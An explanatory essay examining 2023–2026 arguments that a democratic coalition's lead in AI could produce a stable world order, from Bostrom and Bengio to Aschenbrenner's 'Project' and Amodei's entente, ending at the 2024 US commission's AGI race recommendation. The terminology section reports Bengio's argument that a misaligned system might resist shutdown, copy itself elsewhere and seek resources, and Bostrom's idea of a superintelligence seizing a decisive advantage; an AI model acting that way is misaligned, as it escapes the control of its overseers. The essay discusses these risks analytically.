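# Could a democratic coalition's lead in AI secure a stable world order? The arguments of 2023–2025 and the replies

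## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

Since about 2022, technology executives, AI researchers and US officials have argued over which countries should be first to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). One answer, which became prominent in Washington and Silicon Valley, is that democracies should get the most powerful AI first. Its proponents say this lead will then let democracies bring about a lasting peace and keep the technology safe.

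The first part of the claim resembles any other call to win a technological race. The second part, that winning could end the rivalry between states, is odder. Nobody expected this of a lead in jet engines, and those who expect it of AI do so because of what they think AI will become.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI that does nearly all of them vastly better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he applied it to any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

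An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes programmers building artificial programmers, which then program themselves. This could turn a small national lead into a large one. A country six months behind stays roughly six months behind if AI research continues at a human pace, but if research speeds up tenfold in the leading country alone, that country makes five years of progress, at the earlier pace, in the same six months.

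Developers train a modern AI model by running a learning program over huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, which make up the finished model. In the Council on Foreign Relations talk *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, explained why chips matter so much. He said that even fairly simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks with more computation and data, and that he and his colleagues had followed this trend since models cost $1,000 to train. Governments can stop chips at a border because they are physical goods, but a thief can steal a model by copying the file that contains its weights.

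Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023), a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, compared the difficulty to a badly drafted contract. One party can never spell out everything it wants from another, and a very competent second party may follow the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them. Bengio argued that self-preservation could lead to this. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a slightly misaligned system might come to resist shutdown, copy itself to other computers and seek the resources it needs to keep running. Amodei did not go that far in his talk, but he granted the underlying problem, saying that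 developers "grow" models more than they build them and that no test before release can establish everything a model can do.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom also supplied the idea that connects a lead in AI to a world order. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined and achieve what Bostrom called "complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since the dominant party may have to withstand every present and future attack. By that test, a country with enough missiles to destroy its enemies does not have a decisive advantage if they can destroy it in return.

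Whoever holds such an advantage could form what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. That agency could be a world government, a tyrant, or a machine.

A country can have a decisive advantage and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, yet its plan to put atomic energy under international control failed. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Stalin saw that the US-aligned countries could easily outvote the Soviet side on the Security Council. Washington did not impose the plan by force. The same article reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that keep humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not hold back an artificial system. Humans are reluctant, for instance, to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling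 it.

Bostrom was mostly issuing a warning. In *Superintelligence*, the first superintelligence itself obtains the advantage and could then form a singleton. He also held that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system need not share any human values. The argument that AI could make a coalition of democracies secure therefore needs a further assumption, that the coalition controls the system.

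### Why one lead might remove many dangers

If the coalition keeps control, a secure early lead is attractive because a single actor far ahead of everyone else could in principle restrain reckless developers, rogue states and hostile powers together, without first having to persuade each of them. Advanced AI could be dangerous in the hands of a careless company, a terrorist group or a hostile government, or if a system escaped its makers' control. Ordinary regulation probably won't reach all these dangers. Bengio pointed out that some jurisdictions will have weak rules or none, that companies and armies under competitive pressure may skimp on safety, and that criminals will deliberately ignore the rules.

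To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose ten developers are working on superintelligence and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If one developer gets far enough ahead to stop the other nine, the chance drops to 2 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the winner's own risk stays at 2 per cent, even though the winner had to race nine others. If haste pushes that risk above 18 per cent, the world would have been better off with ten slow developers. The calculation also leaves out what the winner might deliberately do with its power.

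The argument so far does not require the winner to be a democracy, but Bengio gave two reasons for preferring one. Authoritarian governments lack checks and balances, so their leaders tend to act on mistaken beliefs with too much confidence. These governments also care more about keeping power than about risks to their own people or to humanity. He likened a dictator to a learning program that uses only one interpretation of its data, and democratic decision-making to one that weighs every plausible interpretation. This analogy is not evidence about how governments handle dangerous technology. The argument about checks and balances is also a reason to avoid too large a lead, since a democracy that no one can oppose has lost some of the checks that made it preferable. Bengio accepted this, writing that all of humanity could be in danger if one democratic country controlled the most advanced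 systems and its democracy then failed.

### From chip controls to a call for a coalition

The first large government measure that fits the claim predates most public statements of it. On 7 October 2022, some weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. Officials justified the rules by China's military modernisation and its surveillance of its citizens, without appealing to superintelligence. But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should have as large a lead as possible.

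Amodei later gave the controls a rationale closer to the claim. He estimated at the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. He concluded that chips still matter, whereas others concluded that a rival could do without many of them. He reasoned that at any given moment a developer with more chips gets a better model, and that denying an adversary the best model becomes more important as models improve. By his estimate, if a rival learns the cheaper methods as fast as everyone else, it would be one year behind with a quarter of the leader's budget and two years behind with a sixteenth, so a lead of that size would be decisive only if a year or two were enough.

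Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the wider political case at about the same time. In *The Global Struggle for Tech Mastery*, Schmidt (2022) argued that the United States and its allies have a fundamental interest in seeing that democracies design, build and govern the technology platforms of the future. He returned to the subject in Foreign Affairs with *Innovation power: Why technology will define the future of geopolitics* (2023). Although he wanted the United States to stay ahead, he proposed in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that rivals explore limits on AI capabilities while they compete, and that Washington combine selective decoupling from China with collaboration where the two countries' interests meet.

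The argument sharpened in the spring of 2023, when safety became central to the public debate. In March Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. Two months later he joined the heads of AI companies in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen answered in June with *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the site of his firm, a16z. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*, put its length at nearly 7,000 words, most of them dismissing the fears then in circulation. Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is not alive and has no goals. He argued that existing laws would deal with most misuse, and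 defensive uses of AI with much of the rest. He accepted one danger: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He wanted the United States and the West to develop and adopt AI as fast as they could, on the model of Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union.

So Andreessen puts victory first and sees hardly any separate problem of safety. This view depends on his claim about goals, which does not answer Bengio's argument. A system can pursue something its operator did not intend without being alive, just as a contractor can exploit a loophole without being wicked. Andreessen endorsed the first half of the coalition claim, but his own case also gives reasons to doubt the second. Arguing against proposals to ban AI, he said that it is only mathematics and code, that it will be everywhere "like air", and that only totalitarian policing could stop its spread.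 If so, a Western lead would be hard to keep for long, and even harder to use to restrain anyone.

His case nonetheless had an audience. In July 2023, Andreessen said that conversations with policymakers changed once someone brought up China (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*).

Bengio's plan, published that September, also began with a group of democracies but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether they should try to win. He wanted a network of non-profit laboratories in several democratic countries, funded mostly by governments but independent of any one of them, to build AI systems that could defend humanity against rogue ones. The laboratories would share their methods with each other but keep them secret from outsiders. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance, since a bid for dominance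 would start an arms race in which safety came second. They would coordinate with a body representing all countries, including non-democratic ones, and pass on much of what they learned about safety.

Here the lead is over rogue AI systems and people who would misuse AI. Within the network Bengio wanted rough equality, so that if one laboratory lost control of its system, or one member country ceased to be a democracy, the others would have comparable power to oppose it. In his blog post *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he listed avoiding a single point of failure first among the things the plan depended on. The plan's weakness is that outsiders such as the government in Beijing would have to take the rule against dominance on trust, because the laboratories would be secret, work closely with the members' national-security agencies and try to stay ahead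 of all published research.

Most newspaper readers met Sam Altman's version of the claim. Altman, the head of OpenAI, set it out in *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024. He described two futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits, and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's stated aim of leading in AI by 2030. According to Ma's summary, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat* (2024), he also warned that authoritarian governments that led in AI could force companies in the United States and elsewhere to hand over users' data.

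Altman called for a US-led global coalition and four policies, which Axios (2024) quoted at length. He said American firms should protect model weights and training data from theft, government and industry should build far more data centres and power plants, and Washington should set clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment in AI. The fourth policy was global governance, for which he named two models, the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. The atomic agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, but ICANN has no comparable power over anybody's research.

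Altman put security against theft first, so that, in his words, "our coalition maintains the lead in current and future models". He presented reducing the risks of AI as something the world could do properly once the democratic side had prevailed. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), issued the same day, Jason Green-Lowe, director of the safety advocacy group Center for AI Policy, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but thought he did not address the full problem. The group called on Congress to act more decisively on safety. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described the argument as familiar and the policy requests as more detailed than before, with an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

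Altman's two futures also leave out options others had already proposed, including Schmidt's negotiated limits between rivals and the halt Bengio had endorsed. Altman could still be right, but he had an interest in the outcome, because OpenAI needs data centres and gains when governments help build them. By May 2025 OpenAI was offering to help other countries build AI infrastructure as "democratic AI", using the word for a line of business as well as a form of government. The Christian Science Monitor (2025) found the term's meaning elusive.

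Writers disagree about whether winning the AI race conflicts with safety. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that anyone who believes in superintelligence should care a great deal that the free world gets it first, but argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If that is correct, a government need not choose between Andreessen's order of priorities and Bengio's, at least while the precautions place little burden on developers. A pause of many months could force that choice.

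Neither the 2023 statements nor Altman's article explained in detail how a lead in AI would bring about peace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an AI investment fund, had tried to explain this in June 2024 in a long essay that called for a new Manhattan Project. Amodei offered a shorter explanation in October, and in November a US congressional commission recommended that the government fund a race to AGI.

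## How is an AI lead supposed to produce a stable order?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei each described a sequence in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead in AI, becomes too strong to challenge, and then offers the rest of the world a bargain. Both thought peace would depend on how the coalition used its lead, but they proposed using it in different ways.

### Aschenbrenner's sequence

Aschenbrenner published his case in June 2024 as a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. One of them, "The Free World Must Prevail", explains why the lead matters. The next, "The Project", describes the government effort he expected would secure it.

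The sequence starts with the US government taking charge of AI development. Aschenbrenner compared this to the response to Covid in early 2020, when prominent officials played down the danger until the last weeks and Congress then appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10 per cent of GDP. He thought a few more leaps in AI, perhaps with a frightening demonstration such as a system that helps novices make bioweapons, would cause a similar reversal. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion soon after, and superintelligence by 2030. The government could take charge without owning the laboratories. It might work with them as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud-computing companies.

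Aschenbrenner said he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry, but he made an exception for AI because he thought superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence. He did not want a chief executive to command it any more than he wanted Elon Musk to command the nuclear arsenal. He also foresaw a year or so of grave decisions based on ambiguous evidence, such as whether to delay a training run for three months while a rival was catching up. He thought regulators would be too slow to make these decisions and start-ups too exposed to competition, though he was not confident that a government would make them well either.

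The leading laboratories then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), pooling their researchers and chips. A single project can also decide to slow down for safety, whereas competing companies may each be willing to do so only if the others do.

The plan fails unless the merged project can prevent theft. Aschenbrenner judged security at the American laboratories so poor that China could take whatever it wanted. He expected that within a few years the West's better algorithms would give it as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, yet he thought someone could explain the essentials in an hour's phone call. Stolen weights would be worse, because a government that copied the weights of an AI able to do AI research could start its own intelligence explosion without training such an AI itself. He therefore called security almost enough by itself to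 justify a government project. He pictured a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site and accepting strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, while the state guarded the data centres.

If all this succeeds, the coalition has what he called a healthy lead, "say 2 years". He chose that figure to contrast with a two-month lead rather than calculating it. He thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, because each side would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of the other's.

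The coalition can then use some of its lead to make its AI safer. It might pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check more thoroughly that its systems are safe, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. If its rival keeps to the same pace, a coalition that is 24 months ahead will still be 18 months ahead after a six-month pause, while one that is two months ahead will be a month behind after a three-month pause.

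But months of lead that the coalition uses for caution can't also count toward its military advantage. Aschenbrenner wanted the lead to be militarily overwhelming as well, and he thought one to three years might be enough, by comparison with the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War. If military dominance takes 18 months of lead, a coalition with a 24-month lead has only six months for caution. Aschenbrenner's partial answer was that even a few months might be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. But a faster explosion also makes the safety problem harder, because it leaves less time to check each new system before the next one arrives.

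The last step is an offer to China and other adversaries, which Aschenbrenner would make once it is clear that the United States will decisively win. They would then know they had lost and would have no better option than to negotiate. The coalition would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the adversaries would accept a nonproliferation regime, meaning rules, inspections and incentives that keep a dangerous technology from spreading. Aschenbrenner wanted the offer partly to head off what he called "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western effort. But rivals have the strongest reason to attack while the outcome is still open, before the offer would be made. He acknowledged this danger in a footnote, describing a limited window in which every side would be tempted to disable the others' computing clusters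 before one side gained a permanent lead.

### An inner alliance and an outer bargain

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner split the coalition into two tiers. In one, a small group of democracies would build superintelligence together, following the model of the secret Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He wanted to include Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other close allies for their industry. The allies would also act as a check on how the United States used superintelligence.

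The wider tier would be open to non-democracies. Its members would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not use superintelligence offensively against them. They would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments for the AI systems they deploy, and accept limits on applications with military uses. Aschenbrenner cited as models the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. He called the nuclear approach "the only path that's been shown to work", and added that American military power ultimately stood behind it.

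The nuclear precedent fits only part of this plan. Eisenhower made his offer four years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and the Soviet Union was one of the sponsors of the 1968 treaty, which allowed it to keep its weapons. The two superpowers made that bargain with countries that had no nuclear weapons. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the chief rival would have to give up the decisive technology and trust the winner. Nuclear history gives some support to his outer tier as a way of dealing with countries like Brazil or Indonesia, but much less as a way of dealing with China.

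### Did he predict the project or recommend it?

Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was descriptive. He argued that a government that believed superintelligence was close would step in, whatever anyone thought of the idea, and one of his section headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He left open when the state would act, how broad a coalition it could assemble, and whether the people in charge would be competent.

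He also recommended the project, calling it the only sane option. He argued that if it was coming anyway, starting early was better, because officials would need a couple of years to tighten security and build a working organisation. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since even the vice-president had known nothing of the Manhattan Project.

The forecast and the recommendation are open to different objections. Someone can doubt that the US government will ever merge the laboratories and still think the project a good idea. The objection that the project would start a war is to the recommendation, and showing that the project is inevitable doesn't answer it. If the project is both coming and dangerous, it may be more sensible to make it slower or more open than to hurry to begin. The forecast can also influence events, because a government in Beijing that reads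 a confident prediction of an American crash program has a reason to start its own.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei gave a shorter account in October 2024, in the fourth section of *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, and he was less hopeful about peace. He saw no strong reason to think AI would inherently favour democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict and because better propaganda and surveillance suit autocrats. He called the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and argued that people who wanted AI to favour democracy would have to bring that about.

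His "current guess" at how to do it was the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up its systems quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. This gives it a clear advantage, which Amodei thought could be temporary. The coalition then uses AI to gain "robust military superiority" as a stick, and as a carrot it offers more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei, too, compared the offer to Atoms for Peace.

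Under this strategy, each country that joins the coalition adds to its market and strength and leaves those outside more isolated. Eventually even the worst adversaries find it better to accept the bargain Amodei describes, in which they "give up competing with democracies" to get the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe. A lead of a few years could therefore give the coalition a lasting advantage, because most of the world would already belong to it by the time others caught up technically.

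Amodei called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the United States and its allies with no rival of comparable strength, and in an eternal 1991 that advantage would not fade. Around that time, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was arguing that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. Amodei acknowledged that history had not gone that way, and that American policymakers had been wrong to expect trade to liberalise China. He added that achieving an eternal 1991 would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance incentives and pressure.

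Whether the coalition expands depends on each government's reasons for joining. A small democracy gives up little and gains a good deal. In an autocracy, benefits such as better medicine and faster growth go largely to the population, while the ruler could lose power if promoting democracy works. So the governments with the most to lose would join last, though they are the ones the strategy most needs to win over. The coalition would then have to rely more on coercion than it did with earlier members.

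In a footnote, Amodei attributed the word "entente" to a forthcoming paper of that title from RAND, a research institute that has long advised the US government, and said the paper set out roughly the same strategy. He gave no author or date, and RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title since, so it is hard to tell how much of the strategy is RAND's and how much is his. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the idea, also connected the name with Amodei and RAND in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, and added that others privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

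Taken together, RAND's later publications do not endorse the entente. *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* is similar in spirit, since it recommends that Washington work closely with Tokyo on advanced AI to keep China from dominating the technology. But *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage, poses serious risks to the United States. Inspired by the Cold War nuclear balance, it proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

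### Where the two plans part

Aschenbrenner wanted the state to command a single project, while Amodei asked only for "close cooperation" between private AI companies and democratic governments. Amodei had an interest in the looser arrangement because he runs one of the companies that a merger would absorb, but there is also a principled reason for it, since separate companies leave power less concentrated. They also leave the coalition with several laboratories racing one another, the problem Aschenbrenner's merger was meant to solve.

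They differed more sharply over democracy. Aschenbrenner wanted the democratic side to win so that free countries would survive. He wrote that he believed strongly in democracy because he did not know what the right values were and wanted to preserve ways of finding and correcting mistakes. His bargain would leave other governments as they were, whereas Amodei wanted the coalition to change them. Amodei hoped democracies would win the "information war" by providing channels of information and AI services that autocracies could not block or monitor. He imagined every dissident having an AI as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

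Aschenbrenner's terms are easier for a ruler in Beijing to accept than Amodei's. Aschenbrenner offered noninterference and a pledge against attack. Amodei offered material benefits and relief from having to face a stronger enemy, but an autocrat who accepted could still expect the coalition to send uncensored AI to his citizens. But Aschenbrenner's terms leave people living under dictatorships with less hope, and he had warned that AI could make a dictator's rule permanent. His limits on military and other dual-use applications might keep the most repressive tools out of a dictator's hands, but checking this would require inspections inside the country's police and security services, and such inspections are hard to reconcile with noninterference.

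### Amodei's restatements in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of what he again called "powerful AI". He used the term for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at many times human speed, which he described as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought such systems might be one or two years away and would very probably arrive within a few years.

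In 2024 Amodei had presented a lead as a way for democracies to set terms. Now he also presented it as a way to gain time. Denying autocracies chips and chip-making equipment would give democracies a "buffer" of a few years that they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully, which is nearly the same as Aschenbrenner's idea of cashing in the lead. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that the buffer could not last longer because the autocracies would eventually make their own chips. Instead of a merger, he wanted a common legal framework to restrain the companies inside democracies. He ruled out stopping the technology altogether, arguing that autocracies would carry on and no one could enforce a halt.

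He was also franker about conflicts among his aims. He wrote that taking time to build AI safely was "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries. When he listed those who might misuse AI to seize power, he put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with strong AI industries second, and AI companies, by implication including his own, lower down. He therefore wanted democracies to use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he considered mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate.

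A passage by Amodei makes a settlement with rivals look harder than it did in 2024. He argued that a coalition with predominance in AI could go beyond defending itself against autocracies and "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses". He thought a balance of power would not be enough, because each bloc could still use AI to permanently repress its own population. A stronger version of his position, which he raised as a possibility, is that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. A coalition that believed this would find it difficult to promise any autocracy that it could remain autocratic.

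In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, published its own version. *2028* (2026) contrasts a future in which the United States and its allies have a commanding lead with one in which Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind. It estimated that American systems were then at least several months ahead, and argued that tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. With that lead, if an American laboratory made a large advance in 2028, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The upper end of this range matches Aschenbrenner's healthy lead. Anthropic was recommending restrictions on its own competitors, which is a reason to look for independent support for its estimates.

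Anthropic also expected a continuing contest over models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad and political stability, and rejected the idea of a race that one side conclusively wins. This view is probably more realistic, but it removes the moment when rivals see that they have lost, on which Aschenbrenner's offer depended. A government a year or two behind in an endless contest may prefer to wait and keep trying. Anthropic hoped, more modestly, that talks with China on AI safety would go best while the United States had a large advantage, and that the lead would help democracies get favourable terms.

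The fullest description of the coalition itself came in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei still thought a lead would be formidable, and compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. But most of the section on democracies is about what members would do for one another:

- They would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries.
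- They would coordinate their safety rules, and their intelligence and police services would work together against misuse.
- They would spread the economic benefits of AI within the coalition and to developing countries.
- They would defend one another, with joint production of cyberdefences and drones and shared intelligence.
- They would renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

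Each member would remain sovereign. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit countries "less naturally aligned" that met its standards, ideally until the whole world belonged. Those that refused would face containment. Members would thus have to accept limits on how they use AI against their own people, whereas in 2024 the condition of entry was support for a campaign to promote democracy. An imperfect democracy or a mild autocracy might conceivably accept such limits. The Chinese government, as Amodei describes it, could not do so without giving up much of its system of control. The technology site The Decoder ran the headline *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

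Amodei had by now moved some way toward Aschenbrenner's position on government control. He wanted mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed. He still opposed full state control, writing that neither governments nor companies could safely have full charge of AI and that each needed checks. He accepted that stronger measures might become necessary if AI systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

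According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), on 12 June, the day after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was a form of state control, though far from the merger Aschenbrenner had forecast for about this time. It also shows how easily control can work against a coalition, since restrictions on all foreigners affect allies as well as adversaries, and Amodei's carrot depends on a US government that is willing to share.

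### Six premises

The two plans differ in their details, but either can end in a stable order under democratic leadership only if roughly six things are true.

1. **The lead exists and can be kept.** The coalition is ahead, and neither theft, smuggling nor a rival's own efforts close the gap too soon. Aschenbrenner made this conditional on much better security, Amodei on tighter chip controls.
2. **The lead is decisive.** Being ahead in AI gives the coalition enough military and economic strength to set terms, even for rivals with nuclear weapons.
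3. **The coalition controls its systems.** The AI that gives it the advantage does what its operators intend, including when AI systems carry out most of the research on their successors.
4. **Rivals do not stop it first.** No adversary sabotages the data centres, starts a war, or otherwise wrecks the project while it still can.
5. **The terms hold.** Rivals accept the bargain and keep to it, and the coalition keeps its side when nobody can force it to.
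6. **The coalition stays democratic and united.** No leader or faction turns the technology on its own citizens, and the allies do not fall out over how to use it.

The fifth premise faces what scholars of war call a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Aschenbrenner's coalition would promise noninterference just when interference had become easy. Its rivals might believe the current president's promise but doubt that the next president would keep it. If they do, the fourth premise is weaker too, because a government that expects to be at the mercy of its enemies has less to lose by striking early.

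Amodei's January 2026 version doesn't need all six if its purpose is only to gain time for safety. A buffer is useful even if it never becomes decisive, and no rival has to sign an agreement. The coalition would still have to be ahead, keep control of its systems and avoid an attack. But it would then come out of the transition with safer AI and much the same rivals, not the "eternal 1991" he had described.

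### The arithmetic

A plan that depends on several things going right is less likely to succeed than any one of them. If each of the six premises has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

At 0.9 each it is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

On these assumptions, someone who is 80 per cent confident of each step should expect the plan to fail about three times in four. For success to be more likely than not, each step needs a probability of at least 89 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei gave probabilities for the steps.

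Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises is a useful corrective to a story in which every step sounds plausible, but it does not refute the plan, partly because the premises are not independent. A large, secure lead makes control easier by giving the coalition time to test its systems, and good security against spies also helps against saboteurs. Suppose the world is equally likely to be orderly, with each premise having a probability of 0.95, or chaotic, with each at 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all six hold rises from 0.26 to (0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) / 2, or about 0.41.

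Other connections work against the plan. The more decisive the lead is expected to be, the more reason rivals have to attack before it arrives. A decisive lead also makes the coalition's promises harder to believe and tempts its own leaders more. If each of the six premises has a 0.8 chance of holding, the chance that all six hold can range from zero, if the premises conflict often enough, to 0.8, if they all hold or fail together. At 0.9 each, the range is from 0.4 to 0.9. It is better to take the premises in order and estimate how likely each is given that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these estimates is valid whether or not the premises are independent, but each estimate takes more thought. In particular, one has to estimate the chance that rivals hold back when the coalition's lead really is about to become decisive, which may be a good deal lower than the chance that they hold back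 in general.

The more important reason is that Aschenbrenner and Amodei were comparing the plan with alternatives. Aschenbrenner dismissed an early safety treaty as too easy to break and called a healthy lead for democracies the main hope, "perhaps the only" one. He never claimed that success was likely. Amodei likewise presented the entente as his best guess, and he argued against a halt on the grounds that nobody could make authoritarian governments observe it. A plan with a 26 per cent chance of success is still the right choice if every alternative is worse.

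How much worse depends on what happens when each option fails. If the lead disappears, the world is left with something like today's rivalry. Loss of control or a major war could be far worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stable order is worth 1, continued rivalry 0.5 and catastrophe 0. A bid for dominance with a 26 per cent chance of a stable order, a 34 per cent chance of rivalry and a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe is worth 0.43. An attempt at a treaty might have only a 10 per cent chance of producing a stable order. If its chance of catastrophe is also 40 per cent, leaving 50 per cent for rivalry, it is worth 0.35 and the bid for dominance is better. If its chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, leaving 70 per cent for rivalry, it is worth 0.45 and is the better option, even though it is much less likely to produce a stable order. A critic can therefore accept that no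 treaty would work as well as Aschenbrenner's plan at its best and still prefer to try for one, provided that failed negotiations do less damage than a failed bid for dominance.

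## What did the 2024 US commission recommend, and what followed?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a government race to AGI first on its list of recommendations. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to monitor how economic ties with China affect national security and to report every year. The leaders of both parties in Congress choose its 12 members. The commission holds hearings and receives classified briefings, but it cannot fund a program or order anyone to start one, and Congress is free to ignore its advice.

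The commissioners made 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, and ranked AGI first among the ten they considered most important. All 12 voted to submit the report, but they were voting on the whole document, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them felt about AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted in *Situational Awareness* that in about 2026 or 2027 Washington would start asking whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, so the commission was early by his timetable.

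### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It named two specific measures.

One was to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. Congress normally appropriates money a year at a time, so a company may hesitate to build a data centre for a government customer that could lose its funding the next year. A multiyear contract reduces that risk.

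The other was a "DX" rating for items in what the commission called the AI ecosystem. The US government can require suppliers to fill defence orders before other orders, and DX is the higher of the two ratings it uses for this. If an AI project with a DX rating and a hospital both order electrical transformers from the same factory, the factory has to fill the AI project's order first. A rating affects only the priority of orders, so Congress would still have to provide the money, although MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described the rating as giving AI programs top funding and resources.

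The recommendation did not specify a sum, a lead agency or a deadline. Aschenbrenner had proposed merging the laboratories, but the commission did not, and it set no conditions for safety. It also proposed a race to AGI without saying what the United States should do after winning. Aschenbrenner and Amodei had both described an offer that the winners would make to their rivals.

### The evidence about China

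The commission made its case in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), a chapter of its full report. It argued that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, particularly where being first brings an advantage. Its evidence on China was mostly about ambition, money and military use.

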